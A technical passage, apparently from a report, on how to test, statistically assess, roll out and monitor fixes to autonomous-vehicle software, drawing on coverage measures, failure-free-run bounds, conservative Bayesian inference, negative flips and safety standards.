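A common objection to covering arrays is that they give the same weight to a combination that occurs every day as to one that occurs once a decade. For example, testing all eight combinations of rain, light and slope counts each one equally, however often it occurs. Operators have limited time for testing, and a fix that handles common conditions may prevent more collisions than one that handles a longer list of rare ones.

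| Controller | Combinations that fail | Encounters that fail, flat and rainy city | Encounters that fail, dry and hilly city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 8 | 9.8% | 14.3% |
| Narrow | 3 of 8 | 1.0% | 13.4% |
| Broad | 1 of 8 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The narrow controller fails in three of eight combinations in both cities. By that count, it is barely better than the original in either city, although it prevents most of the collisions in the flat one. The count is therefore a bad measure of how much a fix helps. It is more useful for choosing tests, because a tester who used only the flat city's common conditions would seldom include a descent and would learn little about the second city.

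In their work on VerticalCAS, Stefani and colleagues accept that equal weighting can direct effort towards improbable encounters. They would let developers leave out combinations with negligible probability if the certification authority agrees. As with Dawson and Fan's priors, wrongly assuming that conditions are independent could make a combination look too rare to test.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to have two properties. Completeness means that the combinations are present, and representativeness means that the data follow the frequencies expected in service. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose measuring representativeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

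D = Σ P ln(P/Q)

where P is the expected share of each value, Q is its share in the test data, and the sum runs over all values of the parameter. D is zero if the shares match. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, but these are their own guidelines and not EASA limits.

The pairwise array for the stopping vehicle would fail this check in the flat city. Half of its tests are on descents, compared with 2% of encounters in that city, so D is about 0.60. A set of random drives with the right share of descents would have a D close to zero, but it might contain no wet descent at night. A tester who needs both to match exposure and to cover the combinations can run two sets of tests, or run all eight combinations equally often and weight the results by exposure, as in importance sampling.

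The divergence check also considers one parameter at a time. If it rains in 30% of encounters and 30% occur at night, a test set with the same shares would have zero divergence on both parameters even if it never rained at night. Stefani and colleagues rely on the completeness check to catch the missing combination. But a single test on a rainy night would satisfy that check, even though about 9% of the flat city's encounters are on wet roads at night.

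*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) instead assigns probabilities to the parts of the operational design domain. The tester draws test cases from the resulting model and can also use it to re-evaluate old results. An operator could then recalculate a fixed system's expected failure rate before moving it to a new city, as long as the old tests included the conditions common there.

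Operators with large archives of recordings can also start with those. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* that building a covering array isn't always practical, but that any existing set of tests covers some combinations and a tester can measure which. Operators can then test the missing combinations in simulation or on a test track, prioritizing them by how likely and how harmful they are.

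No such measure detects a parameter that nobody listed. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues, one of which could help. It calculates how much of the recorded driving fits the tester's catalogue of scenarios, which is the reverse of ordinary coverage. A catalogue might cover every pair of weather, light and road layout and still have no entry for a car that asks a remote assistant whether a school bus has its signals on. If recorded drives contain events that don't fit the catalogue, the tester needs to add a parameter before adding more tests.

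## How many tests show that a fix works

A covering array may include a combination of conditions only once, and one clean run is weak evidence that a fix works. A fix that fails on a fifth of wet descents at night still has an 80% chance of passing a single test of that combination. The tester must therefore decide how many runs each combination needs, and how many miles or encounters to observe once the fix is in service.

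### What a series of clean runs shows

Suppose the fixed vehicle has a true failure rate p. As with random sampling in the search for failures, n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs the bound is just under 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

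*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free series this long would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Calculating that probability would also require a judgment of how likely a low rate was before the test.

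The test runs have to vary as encounters in service do. Replaying one wet night 300 times gives a bound on the failure rate only for that replay.

The tester also has to choose the number of runs, and the number of failures allowed, before starting. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs with no failures or 473 with at most one. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and continues to 473, accepting the fix if there are no more failures. A fix that fails 1% of the time then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Allowing one failure from the start makes a good fix more likely to pass. A fix with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the 299-run test 74% of the time and the 473-run test 92% of the time. If the engineer changes the software to remove the one failure, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

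### Conditions with only a few tests

Suppose the tester draws 300 encounters at random from the flat, rainy city, where 2% of encounters are on descents, and the vehicle passes them all. About six of the 300 will have been on descents.

| Clean runs in a condition | 95% upper bound on its failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The overall failure rate in that city is below 1%, but the rate on descents could be as high as 39%. At that rate, the system would fail in about 16% of all encounters in the hilly city, where 40% are on descents. The first row applies to any combination that a covering array tests only once.

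Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each of 20 conditions, with 95% confidence for each one, takes 299 runs without a failure per condition. That is 5,980 runs in total, or about 100 hours at a minute per run. If every condition really failed 1% of the time, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one would pass all its runs and be wrongly declared below 1%. To keep the chance of any false claim to 5%, the tester can allow each condition a twentieth of that, or 0.25%, which takes 597 runs without a failure per condition.

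If the operator will release the fix only when none of the 20 conditions shows a failure, 299 runs in each are enough, because a bad condition has at least a 95% chance of failing at least once in its own runs and blocking the release. The tester needs 597 runs in each to report a bound for whichever conditions pass, for example to allow service in those and exclude the others.

Requiring zero failures in every condition also rejects many good fixes. A fix that fails in one run out of 1,000 in every condition has only a 0.25% chance of completing 5,980 runs without a failure. If it fails in one run out of 100,000, the chance is 94%. The requirement therefore suits a fix that should almost never fail, such as a speed rule with a correct friction estimate, better than it suits a retrained camera network.

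### What can be pooled

A tester can pool runs from different conditions if the claim is about the same mixture of conditions. The 300 random encounters support a claim about the flat city because they contain each condition in that city's proportions. For another city, the tester can reweight the results, as in importance sampling, but the estimate for descents will still rest on only six runs.

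Using runs in one condition as evidence about another requires assuming that both have the same failure rate. Knowing how the mechanism works can sometimes justify this. For example, a speed rule based on stopping distance doesn't depend on the colour of the object ahead, so tests of the rule with red and grey objects can be counted together. Tests of the camera that detects the object can't be, because colour can affect detection.

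A weaker assumption is that one condition is at least as hard as another, so that passing the harder one counts for both. Engineers assume this when they test a bridge under more load than traffic will apply. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that software usually lacks the continuity this argument needs, because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. The stopping vehicle shows that a fix can change which condition is harder. Before the fix, the vehicle overran by 11.2 m on the wet, flat road at night and by only 0.3 m on the wet descent by day. With the narrow controller, it passes on the flat road at night but fails on the descent by day.

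Statistical models can also pool results partially, by estimating how much the conditions differ and sharing more evidence between them when they differ less. But when no run has failed, the data contain almost no information about how much the conditions differ, so the modeller's assumption about this determines the answer.

### Comparing incidents before and after

In the field, the operator usually has a count of incidents rather than a series of planned runs. Suppose there were 12 incidents before the fix and 6 after it, over periods with equal exposure. If the fix had changed nothing, each of the 18 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either period. The probability of 6 or fewer falling in the second period would then equal the probability of 6 or fewer heads in 18 coin tosses, which is about 0.12. This one-sided p-value is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the drop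 doesn't rule out that the fix changed nothing. A 95% confidence interval for the true change in the incident rate runs from a reduction of about 85% to an increase of about 44%.

A drop from 24 failures to 12 would have a p-value of 0.03, which passes the 5% standard. Starting from 12 failures, the count would have to fall to 4 to pass.

To compare incidents before and after a fix, we need both the incident counts and the number of encounters in each period. If the fix made no difference and the later period contained a share s of all encounters, each incident would have had probability s of falling in that period.

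| Encounters after the fix, compared with before | p-value for a fall from 12 incidents to 6 |
|---|---|
| Half as many | 0.61 |
| The same | 0.12 |
| Twice as many | 0.004 |

These calculations assume that incidents are independent, but Waymo's closed-lane entries clearly were not, since seven happened on one day. If the 12 incidents had come from four events of three cars each, and the 6 from two such events, the comparison would be between four events and two, which gives a p-value of 0.34.

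### Regression to the mean and changes in reporting

Operators tend to make fixes after unusually bad periods. Such periods tend to be followed by better ones, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Suppose a fleet averages six incidents a quarter, with no trend. By chance alone, about one quarter in 50 will have 12 or more. Management is most likely to demand a fix after such a quarter, but on average, the next quarter will have six incidents even if the fix does nothing.

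Engineers can remove most of the effect of regression to the mean by leaving the cluster of incidents that prompted the fix out of the "before" count, if a longer record remains. Installing the fix first in a randomly chosen half of the fleet is better still, because both halves then experience the same season, traffic and publicity. Regression to the mean matters less when the engineer has traced the incidents to a specific line of code and shown in reruns that changing it prevents them, because the evidence for the fix then doesn't depend on the count.

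Publicity can also change the share of incidents that people report. Suppose cars illegally pass school buses 30 times before a fix, and observers report 40% of those incidents, or 12. The fix halves the number of incidents to 15, but after news coverage observers report 80% of them, which is again 12. A drop in enforcement would reduce the number of reports and make a useless fix look effective. The operator can avoid both problems by applying one definition of an incident to stored vehicle logs from before and after the fix. Outsiders can use a source whose coverage has stayed constant, such as cameras on the same group of buses.

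### Encounters as the measure of exposure

The failure can happen only when the vehicle meets the relevant conditions, so the failure rate per mile can fall simply because the vehicle meets them less often. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles in spring, meets 10,000 stopped school buses and wrongly passes 12. In summer it drives another 10 million miles, meets 2,500 and wrongly passes 3. The rate per mile has fallen by three-quarters, but the rate per encounter is still 1.2 per thousand.

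The definition of an encounter needs to include those the car handled correctly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how to record encounters this way for a safety monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's plans. They count each decision once, however many sensor readings it used, and tag it with the software version and the conditions. They separately determine what the right decision would have been. This is easy when the monitor let the car continue, because later events show whether that was safe. If the monitor made the car brake, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so the analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

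Counting encounters from the car's own detections leaves out the worst perception errors, because a car that fails to recognise a school bus records neither the encounter nor the failure. Matching the car's location against the buses' GPS records would recover those errors.

### How long a claim takes

To show that a failure occurs at most once per ten million miles on average, a fleet has to drive about 30 million miles without that failure. NHTSA said in October 2025 that Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week. At that rate, the test would take 15 weeks, though it would take less time now because the fleet has grown.

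Software can change before it has been driven far enough to show that a fix works. Waymo's August 2025 release was in wide use for about seven weeks before the company began rolling out a replacement to fix the school-bus defect. That was enough time for roughly 14 million miles of driving. Even with no failures over that distance, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been only about one per five million miles.

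In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a fatality rate no worse than that of human drivers, which in the US was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the time, the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles, according to Paddock, quoted by GlobalSpec. Kalra and Paddock estimated that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles, and concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before release.

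Fleets are now large enough to make the first part of that estimate out of date. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA, and at two million miles a week it would cover 275 million in about two years and eight months. But Waymo drives those miles after release, and its software changes along the way, so the objection to proving safety in advance still holds. Stronger claims would also take far more driving. Showing a fatality rate 20% lower than human drivers', allowing for the deaths that would occur even at that rate, would take about five billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues, who cite the same study. At Waymo's 2025 pace, that would take 48 years.

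### Faults that show themselves once in 5,000 years

Large programs contain many faults that each cause a failure extremely rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (Adams, 1984) on some large systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from fixing a few frequent faults that users met early.

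Those intervals are shorter across a fleet. Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 cars. If that many cars ran continuously, one such fault would cause a failure about every 13 months. If the software had 100 such faults, the fleet would have about 90 failures a year, nearly all with different causes. Each successful fix would prevent only about one failure a year, so an operator could correctly fix the fault behind every incident and see almost no change in the total.

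Fixing such a fault is worthwhile only if the fix is very unlikely to add a worse one. Suppose one fix in 100 introduces a fault that causes a failure once in ten years of execution. On average, each fix then adds 0.001 failures per year of execution and removes 0.0002, so it does five times as much harm as good. Littlewood and Strigini note that some large systems stop improving after a long history of fixes, because another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it.

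Reliability gains slowed during the testing of one command and control system. After 40 failures, each followed by an attempted fix, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of execution time. After 130 failures, it was 1,054. The estimate had grown by a factor of 3.6, while total testing time had grown by a factor of almost 12.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean period implies about the future. For someone with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system survives a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure is

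t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 15 weeks without a failure, the chance of another week without one is about 94%, but the chance of another 15 is 50%. The record alone can't support a claim about a much longer period than it covers.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

*Bayesian inference* is the standard way to add that other evidence. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can honestly specify a full distribution for a rate such as one per 100 million miles, and when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior.

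*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the system already meets an engineering target ε. A mathematical theorem then finds, among all the priors consistent with that statement, the one that gives the least support to the claim. After n clean miles, the confidence that the failure rate is below a bound p, where p is larger than ε, is at least

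θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Under the worst prior, the system just meets the target failure rate ε with probability θ and otherwise just misses the required bound p, which makes the two cases as hard as possible to tell apart. When both rates are small, n miles without a failure multiply the odds that the system meets the target by about e^((p − ε)n).

For a bound of one failure per ten million miles, and a target 100 times stricter, 95% confidence requires these distances.

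| Starting point | Clean miles needed | Weeks at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Classical bound, no prior | 30 million | 15 |
| 90% confident that the target is met | 7.5 million | 4 |
| 50% confident | 30 million | 15 |
| 10% confident | 52 million | 26 |

An assessor who is already 90% confident that the system meets the target has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence takes odds of 19 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double them. When the target is the human fatality rate, Zhao and colleagues calculate that this takes 69 million miles without a fatality, compared with 476 million for an assessor who starts at 10% confidence and 275 million in the classical calculation. No amount of driving without a fatality can support a bound stricter than the target, because the assessor has given no prior reason to believe in one.

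A failure during the test adds many miles to the distance required. With one death, demonstrating a death rate below 0.41 per 100 million miles takes 3.9 billion miles from the 90% starting point. A common alternative, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, would require only 1.15 billion.

### Where the starting confidence comes from

The saving depends on the 90%, which is a judgement. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, on verification of simple safety subsystems, and on how often similar systems turned out to be as good as their developers had believed. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for that last kind of evidence. If all n comparable projects succeeded and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successful fixes out of eight would justify 90%, and 99% would take 98 out of 98. Each fix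 would need to have been in service long enough to show that it had succeeded, and would have to resemble the new fix in ways that nobody knows how to measure for software.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, treat the two-point prior as a harsh reading of the evidence that the assessor's beliefs don't rule out. This is their reply to another objection, that no engineer believes a failure rate can take only two values. The prior isn't meant to represent the assessor's beliefs. They accept that the method is conservative only for a particular claim, model and set of observations. The worst prior for bounding a failure rate isn't the worst for predicting performance over the next million miles, so an assessor who reuses it for that prediction will get an answer that is too optimistic.

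An analysis that ignores the type of failure can greatly underestimate how many tests are needed. Salako and Muhammad considered a safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the monitor never fails, the required number of correct decisions is the same whether or not the analysis distinguishes the two types. But in their example, a monitor that failed once after about 900 billion correct decisions would need about 10 trillion more to restore 95% confidence. The estimate would be about a thousandth of that if the analysis ignored the type of failure. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never make this type of error, no number of further correct decisions is enough, because the single failure is then overwhelming evidence that the monitor isn't a good one.

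These quantities are far beyond any road test because the target is about one failure in ten billion decisions. Even with a modest target, an incident count should record which failure mode occurred. Salako and Muhammad discuss an earlier comparison by Popov that found a similar problem with operating modes, the Bayesian counterpart of the six descents among 300 runs. Conservative inference that treated an autonomous vehicle as a single black box was sometimes more optimistic than an ordinary Bayesian analysis that separated the modes.

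The usual formulas also assume that each decision is independent of the last. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about this, confidence first rose with the number of failure-free decisions, then eventually fell towards zero. A very long run without failures can mean that the system is good, or that it has stayed in easy conditions. A vehicle that fails whenever it rains could still go fifteen weeks without a failure in a dry summer, which is another reason to count encounters by condition.

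### Whether earlier miles still count

A fleet that updates its software every two months could never support a claim that needs 15 weeks of experience if it discarded all earlier experience at each release. Keeping all of that experience would assume that no update ever makes anything worse, but Waymo's August 2025 release did.

Zhao and colleagues calculate an intermediate case. Suppose an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim about the human fatality rate, and the assessor has confidence φ that the new version is no worse.

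| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed from the start. There was 90% confidence that the old version met its engineering target, but there is only an 80% chance that the new version is as good as the old one.

Under this model, beyond a certain point, more clean miles on the old version reduce confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, explain that the assumption still allows the old version to be nearly perfect while the new one just misses the required bound. This possibility gets more weight as the old version's record improves.

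They avoid the problem with a stricter assumption, called *unconditional improvement*, that the new version is no worse than the old one with probability φ, whatever the old version's true failure rate. Clean miles on the old version then always help, but no number of them can guarantee more than φ confidence in a new version with no miles of its own. The new version's own clean miles raise that confidence by the same formula as before, with φ in place of θ. At φ = 90%, a fleet with a very long clean history would still need about 7.5 million clean miles on the new software to support a bound of one failure per ten million miles.

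Whether it is reasonable to assume that a fix is an improvement, whatever the old failure rate was, depends on the type of fix. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor, so that the new system fails only in situations where the old one also failed. A rule that can only lower the vehicle's speed nearly meets this condition for collisions with stationary objects, but not for being hit from behind. Retraining a whole network can change its output in any situation, so there is much less reason to assume an improvement. Engineers therefore need less new driving to check a fix they can analyse than one they can only test.

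All these results assume that the old version ran without the failure in question, which is not true of a version that needed a fix. The old version's miles can still be evidence that the new version rarely fails in other ways, but evidence that the fix works has to come from tests and driving since the fix. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, find that earlier operation helps most while experience after the change is still limited. For this early period, Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini to keep the first deployment small and expand it as operation without failures accumulates.

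### Needing less evidence

If a claim would take too long to test, the operator can redesign the system so that safety doesn't depend on it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this over trying to prove extreme reliability. They cite guidance for British nuclear plants that doesn't allow claims that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing even that rate directly takes about 30,000 demands without a failure.

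A separate emergency brake can reduce the number of tests needed. Showing directly that a vehicle fails to stop in fewer than one in a million encounters takes about three million encounters without a failure. Suppose instead that tests show that the main software fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, and that the brake fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases the main software gets wrong. Each bound takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the two bounds multiply to one in a million.

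The brake has to be tested in situations where the main software fails. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately developed programs failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. A brake tested only in ordinary traffic could have an excellent record and still miss a dark object on a wet night that the main software also misses. The failing cases from the earlier search are the natural source of these tests, weighted by how often each case occurs in service.

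## Checking for new failures, releasing the fix and watching it in use

A fix can cause new failures even when there is strong evidence that it removes the original one. To find them, the engineer runs the old and new versions on the same cases, including many unrelated to the incident. The operator then releases the fix gradually enough to notice any failures the tests missed.

### Comparing the two versions case by case

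Suppose the engineer runs both versions on 10,000 recorded scenes. The new version handles 200 scenes in which the old one failed, but fails in 150 that the old one handled. It therefore handles 50 more scenes overall, which raises the average score by 0.5 percentage points. An engineer who compares only the averages will see a small improvement and miss the 150 new failures.

Pairing the results also gives better evidence that the new version is an improvement. If the two versions scored 90% and 90.5% on separate sets of 10,000 scenes, chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about 12% of the time. When both run on the same scenes, only the 350 scenes where the result changed matter. Of these, 200 improved and 150 got worse, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable only about 0.4% of the time. The new version is therefore very probably better on average,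 although it is worse in 150 known scenes.

Whether those 150 regressions should stop the release depends on what they have in common. If 4% of the scenes are on descents and the regressions are spread evenly, about six of them will be on descents. If 60 of them are on descents, the fix has probably created a new failure region.

Some apparent regressions may not be real, because a simulator can give different results on repeated runs. If 100 of the scenes each pass at random half the time, running the old version twice will show about 25 new failures and 25 new passes. The engineer should first compare two runs of the old version, then rerun several times each scene whose result changed.

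### Negative flips

Researchers who study image classifiers call a newly wrong case a *negative flip*. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In the example above, the rate is 1.5%.

The rate of negative flips can be high even when nobody has tried to change the network's behavior. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the network ResNet-152, trained on the same data from different starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images, so replacing one with the other would make about 5.2% of images newly wrong. If a driving network behaved the same way, retraining it from scratch would cause about 520 regressions in 10,000 scenes, on top of any caused by the fix. Retraining from the old network's weights can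 also cause negative flips.

Yan and colleagues reduce them with *focal distillation*, which trains the new network to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right. It adds this term to the ordinary training loss:

Σ (α + βcᵢ) D(newᵢ, oldᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the old network was right on example i and 0 if it was wrong, and D measures how far apart the two networks' outputs are. With α = 1 and β = 5, the term counts six times as much where the old network was right. The table shows the results for a smaller network, ResNet-18, retrained on the same images.

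| Training of the new network | Its error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Extra weight on images the old network got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Imitating the old network everywhere | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Averaging 16 networks, in both versions | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Averaging works best but takes about 16 times as much computing, which may be more than a vehicle can spare. Focal distillation adds no computing once the network is in use, but some of the new network's corrections are lost. When Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, one version of the method cut negative flips from 4.9% to 2.9%. The error rates imply that the share of images the old network got wrong and the new one got right also fell, from about 9.3% to 6.8%.

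With α above zero, the new network also learns to imitate the old one's mistakes, which are what the engineer wants to fix. Setting α to zero everywhere worked poorly in these experiments, so an engineer would probably do better to drop the imitation term only for the known failures.

The method also helps much less when the new network has to learn new categories, for example if a fix teaches a vehicle to recognise closed lanes. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, explain that each added category narrows the margins between the existing ones, so small shifts can turn right answers into wrong ones. On ImageNet photographs, ordinary training gave a negative flip rate of 9.2%, and the two versions of focal distillation gave 8.1% and 7.6%. Their method, which trains the network to keep wider margins for the old categories, gave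 about 6%, and one version did so without raising the overall error rate.

Other researchers set a limit on negative flips during training, or keep the old model in service and choose between its answer and the new model's case by case, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). *RAGFlip* (2026) cites a proposal to blend the old and new models' weights.

An engineer who uses any of these methods still has to run the comparison, because nobody can reliably predict which cases will flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined possible warning signs in language models, including low confidence and large disagreement between versions, and found none that worked everywhere. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tended to occur on images the networks were uncertain about, but uncertainty didn't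 clearly separate these images from the rest.

Comparing only right and wrong answers can also miss a loss of safety margin. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats lost robustness as a separate kind of regression. A vehicle that stops with 4 m to spare before a fix and 0.2 m afterwards passes the test both times, so the engineer should compare margins as well as outcomes.

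### Why the tests must go far beyond the incident

The *regression set* is the collection of cases that the old version handled and the new one must still handle. It needs to include more than scenes like the incident, because a fix can cause failures in any situation that depends on the changed part. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and the resulting failures appeared at stopped school buses.

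A study of conventional software gives some idea of how often developers miss such damage. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Concurrency bugs, which occur when operations running at the same time interfere with each other, were the hardest of the common types to fix correctly, and 39% of their fixes were incorrect. These bugs are probably the closest equivalent to failures that need several conditions at once.

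These rates are for conventional software, but they come from mature projects whose developers presumably considered each fix finished. An operator would need a good reason to assume its own first fixes do much better.

Yin and colleagues also report that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files involved. We can't tell whether inexperience caused the errors without knowing how many correct fixes came from such developers. The finding is still a reason to ask someone who knows the changed component which other functions use its output, and to add tests for those functions.

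The test set should include a sample of ordinary driving, a covering array across the whole operational design domain, and the tests from every earlier fix. The earlier tests matter because one fix can undo another. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe cases in which the fix for one regression introduced the next.

A test set built around wet nights would leave out most of the ways the stopping vehicle's 12 m/s patch could do harm. For example, a street-cleaning truck might wet the sensor on a dry afternoon and trigger the rule, making the car slow suddenly in fast traffic.

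### Running silently, then releasing in stages

The safest first step on real roads is to run the new version silently. It receives the same sensor data as the old version and computes what it would do, but the old version keeps control. Engineers then review the moments when the two disagree.

A large fleet can gather useful evidence this way. The school-bus defect led to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, four weeks of silent running at two million miles a week would cover about seven such events.

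Silent running can show only what the new version would do next in a situation the old version created. If the old version drives away from a school bus, the log may show that the new one would have stayed, but not whether it would still have been waiting 20 seconds later. Silent running also cannot show how drivers behind would react to a car that slows down more often.

The operator then gives the new version control of part of the fleet. That part should include enough cars and cover the range of operating conditions. The narrow controller described earlier fails in 1.0% of encounters in the flat, rainy city and 13.4% in the dry, hilly one. Suppose the first stage covers 100 encounters, with a person in each car ready to take over. If all 100 are in the flat city, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures. If 50 are in each city, the chance is less than 0.1%.

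Releasing a fix slowly prolongs any harm the old version is already causing. Austin's schools counted about 1.5 illegal passes a week in autumn 2025. If a fully effective fix reached the cars evenly over four weeks instead of all at once, the delay would allow about three more passes. The operator can reduce that harm by keeping cars that still run the old version away from the conditions in which it fails.

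### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before a release, the operator should write down which events will halt it. Once the release is under way, people who have worked on the fix for weeks can usually find a reason why an incident doesn't count. A plan for the stopping vehicle might look like this.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The vehicle hits an object or a person | Suspend driving in those conditions the same day |
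| The original symptom recurs once, whatever the apparent cause | Limit operation in those conditions and reopen the diagnosis |
| The vehicle fails at something the old version handled | Return to the old version, with its temporary limits |
| Hard braking reaches twice its usual weekly count | Pause the next stage and investigate |

Returning to the old version, or *rolling back*, also brings back the original failure, so the third response restores the old limits too, such as a ban on driving when it is wet and dark. If the original failure is worse than the new one, the operator may do better to keep the fix and restrict where the system runs.

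A single event is a reasonable trigger for something as serious as a collision, but common events need a higher threshold. If the cars in the first stage normally brake hard ten times a week in total, a trigger at 20 in a week would go off by chance in about one week in 300. If the fix doubled the rate, the trigger would go off within two weeks about 78% of the time. A threshold of 15 would catch the problem sooner, but would raise a false alarm about once every 12 weeks.

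### Searching for the symptom under other causes

An engineer who searches the logs only for the cause that the fix addressed will miss failures with other causes. For the school-bus defect, a search for times the priority logic moved the car would have missed the January 2026 incident in Austin, where the car drove on after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. A search for every time a car passed a bus with its stop arm out would have found the incident, as long as the car had recorded the arm.

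Near misses give earlier warning because they are more common than failures. For the stopping vehicle, the engineer could record every stop with less than 1 m to spare and check whether these stops become more frequent as the tyres wear.

When the symptom recurs, the engineer should check whether the vehicle was running the new version and whether the fix took effect. If the fix took effect, it was too weak or another mechanism was also at work. If it should have taken effect but didn't, the vehicle probably misclassified the conditions, for example by classifying a wet road as dry. If the fix didn't apply to those conditions, the engineer has found either a part of the failure region that the fix never covered or a different failure mode.

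Any of these answers means reopening the diagnosis. Operators should also count how often they reopen a diagnosis. Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened*, suggest that a fair number of reopened bugs could indicate an unstable system.

### What standards and UN rules require after a change

Outside assessors mostly check whether the developer has a sound process for handling changes, rather than whether a fix passes a set test. The international standard ISO 21448 (2022 edition) covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. Under it, the developer should plan field monitoring before release and evaluate hazards that appear in use. The US standard UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) centres on a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each claim. After a change, the developer has to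 work out which claims it affects and update them. Under both standards, the developer decides how much evidence is enough.

The January school-bus incident shows how the two standards differ in emphasis. Under ISO 21448, the developer would treat a wrong answer from a remote assistant as a newly discovered condition that triggers a hazard, analyse it and look for similar conditions. Under UL 4600, the incident would contradict a claim such as "the car stays stopped for a school bus", so the developer would have to correct the safety argument as well as fix the car.

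UN Regulation 156, on software updates, applies in countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The manufacturer must have a system for managing updates and must assess whether each one affects a function that the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval. The regulation also requires that a vehicle return to its previous software or reach a safe state if an update fails to install, but this doesn't help when a fix installs correctly and the vehicle then drives badly.

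A broader UN regulation on automated driving isn't yet in force. UN News (2026) reported in June that the UN forum had adopted it and expected it to take effect in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice on 30 July that gives member countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before late January 2027. It won't take effect at all if more than a fifth of them object.

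The new rules would require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* describes safety management over the system's whole life. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a parallel global technical regulation also requires a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring and reporting after deployment. It is less clear how these rules will treat a particular fix. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group still listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics to address in May 2026.

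### How a US recall query works

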